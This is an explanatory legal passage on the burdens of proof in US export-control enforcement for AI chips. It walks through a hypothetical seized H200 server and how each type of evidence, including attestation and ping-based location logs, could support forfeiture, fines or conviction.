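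The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs much less proof to impose a fine. In 2009 it found that Wayne LaFleur had taken a boat to Cuba without a licence, because the evidence showed that this had "more probably than not" happened. The administrative law judge had recommended a penalty that included an $8,000 fine. The *Final Decision and Order* treats the violation, like most under the EAR, as a strict liability offence, so BIS didn't have to prove that LaFleur knew about the rule, or even that the boat was going to stay in Cuba.

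Some administrative charges do require proof of knowledge. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Partial Remand and Final Denial Order* (2020), the official reviewing the case found that Nordic Maritime, a Singaporean company, had knowingly violated the EAR and made false statements. According to the Bureau's *Penalties*, the maximum administrative fine in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $300,000 server, the maximum would be $600,000.

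Hearings are also less formal. Under BIS rules, the judge accepts any evidence that is relevant and not too repetitive, and gives it the weight it deserves. The judge may read a sworn statement instead of hearing the witness, after giving the other side a chance to object, and may accept an unclassified summary of secret material. The judge must still recommend dismissing any charge the evidence doesn't support.

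In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues to take property. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 generally requires it to show that forfeiture is more likely than not justified. The Act exempts customs cases and seizures under a 1917 law on illegal exports, which the government can still use alongside modern export-control penalties. In those cases the government needs only probable cause, a reasonable basis for its belief, and the owner must then prove that the goods should not be forfeited.

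These differences affect how the government can use statistical checks. In the earlier example of five handovers, a chip that its listed holder couldn't produce had a 45 percent chance of having been diverted. That might amount to probable cause but falls short of more likely than not. In the ping example, a chip that failed to respond had an 81 percent chance of having been diverted if few lawful chips were offline. That exceeds the more-likely-than-not threshold, but courts are generally reluctant to hold someone responsible based on statistics without evidence about the particular item.

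### One seized server

Suppose a server with eight H200s needs an export licence for China but not for Malaysia. A Texas company buys one and tells the builder that it will stay in Dallas. Soon afterwards, the company's freight forwarder files an export declaration for "computer adapters" going to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The reseller's ledger lists an order from a customer in Shenzhen, dated five days before the shipment left Texas. For three weeks, the chips answer pings from a landmark server in Hong Kong in 2 milliseconds. The H200 server later comes back to Texas for repair, and agents there seize it along with the company owner's phone.

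| Evidence | What it helps to prove | How the defence could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The builder made this server, with this serial number | Someone moved or copied the labels |
| Attestation after the seizure | Seven of the eight chips have keys that the builder listed for this server | The eighth chip doesn't match, so the builder's list may be unreliable |
| Export filing | A shipment for the Texas company left for Malaysia as "adapters" | The filing doesn't identify the server, and the forwarder chose the description |
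| Reseller's ledger | The Shenzhen customer had ordered the server before it left Texas | The reseller backdated the entry, or sold the server without telling the company |
| Location log | The chips were in China for three weeks | The clock was faulty, or someone had copied the keys |
| Messages | The owner knew about the customer and the licence rule | Someone else used the phone, or the translation is wrong |

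Rule 902(7) allows a court to admit a maker's label without further proof that it is genuine. A court could admit a copied label the same way, so the defence could easily attack the labels here. The attestation is stronger evidence. The defence could argue that a technician may have replaced the eighth chip during a repair, but a registry entry for the repair would answer that objection.

The location log is unusually good evidence because the landmark was close. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel at most 300 kilometres and back in 2 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond reply means the chips were within 300 kilometres of Hong Kong, and all the land within that distance is Chinese territory. A landmark in Singapore could not have placed the chips in China, because a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip. An expert would have to explain this to the jury, and under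 Rule 702 the judge must first find the expert's method reliable.

Prosecutors can more easily use the reseller's ledger against the reseller, as its own statement, than against the Texas company. To use it against the company, they would need the foreign certificate or evidence that the reseller was part of the conspiracy.

The table below estimates what the government could achieve as it gathers more evidence. To prove an unlicensed export to China, the government would also need evidence that BIS had not issued a licence.

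| Evidence available | Forfeiture of the server | BIS fine for the Texas company | Conviction of its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and attestation | No | No | No |
| Plus the builder's sale record and the export filing | Probable | Probable, for the false filing | Unlikely |
| Plus the ledger and location log | Very likely | Very likely, for the unlicensed export as well | Possible |
| Plus the messages | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |

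Labels and attestation identify the server the agents have, and owning that server is not an offence. The ledger and location log show that it reached China. The order date matters because strict liability doesn't make the Texas company responsible for every later sale. If the reseller had found the Shenzhen customer a month after delivery, the unlicensed re-export would have been the reseller's violation.

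Even with the log and the ledger, the owner could claim to have believed that the server would stay in Malaysia. A jury might reject that claim because of the lie to the builder and the false description. Juries can convict on circumstantial evidence. In *Kulik*, the driver told an officer that he had left Chicago around 4 February, but his log book showed that he was in south Texas from 2 to 6 February. The Tenth Circuit thought the jury could infer that he had been waiting for the marijuana. If the jury accepted that the owner wrote the messages in the server example, it would have much less to infer.

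### What prosecutors have relied on

The evidence prosecutors have made public in AI chip cases mostly concerns what people said and did. The Department of Justice announcement of the Gatekeeper charges describes false statements about customers, relabelled boxes, misleading export papers and money from China. It doesn't mention attestation or location checks. Several of the allegations bear directly on whether the defendants knew the exports were illegal. Prosecutors claim, for example, that Yuan agreed to direct the inspectors not to say the goods were going to China. Someone who believed the shipment was lawful would have had little reason to agree to that.

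False statements to a seller can also be useful evidence. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, advises companies to consider asking for end-user certificates even when the buyer is American. A dishonest buyer can still lie on the certificate, but this creates a written record of the lie. The U.S. Code makes it an offence to mislead the Commerce Department about an export, whether directly or through another person. A company that gives the department information about a licence must also report any later change in the facts or in its intentions. An operator who truthfully told the department it would keep 10,000 chips and later decided to sell 400 would break the law by not reporting the change.

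Prosecutors in the Super Micro case could use a witness or a certificate to authenticate the footage of people relabelling replica servers. Furman's committee is also studying how courts should handle claims that a video is a deepfake. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), a draft rule would require anyone making that claim to support it with evidence first. The committee has not approved the draft, but under such a rule a defendant couldn't cast doubt on the footage merely by pointing out that AI can generate video.

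Sun's guilty plea is of limited use against Liaw, because Rule 803(22) lets prosecutors use an earlier conviction to prove the facts behind it only if the conviction was the defendant's own. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1899, when it ruled that prosecutors could not use the convictions of three thieves to prove, against the man accused of receiving the goods, that the goods were stolen. Sun could still testify, and Liaw's lawyers could then question him about his deal with the prosecutors.
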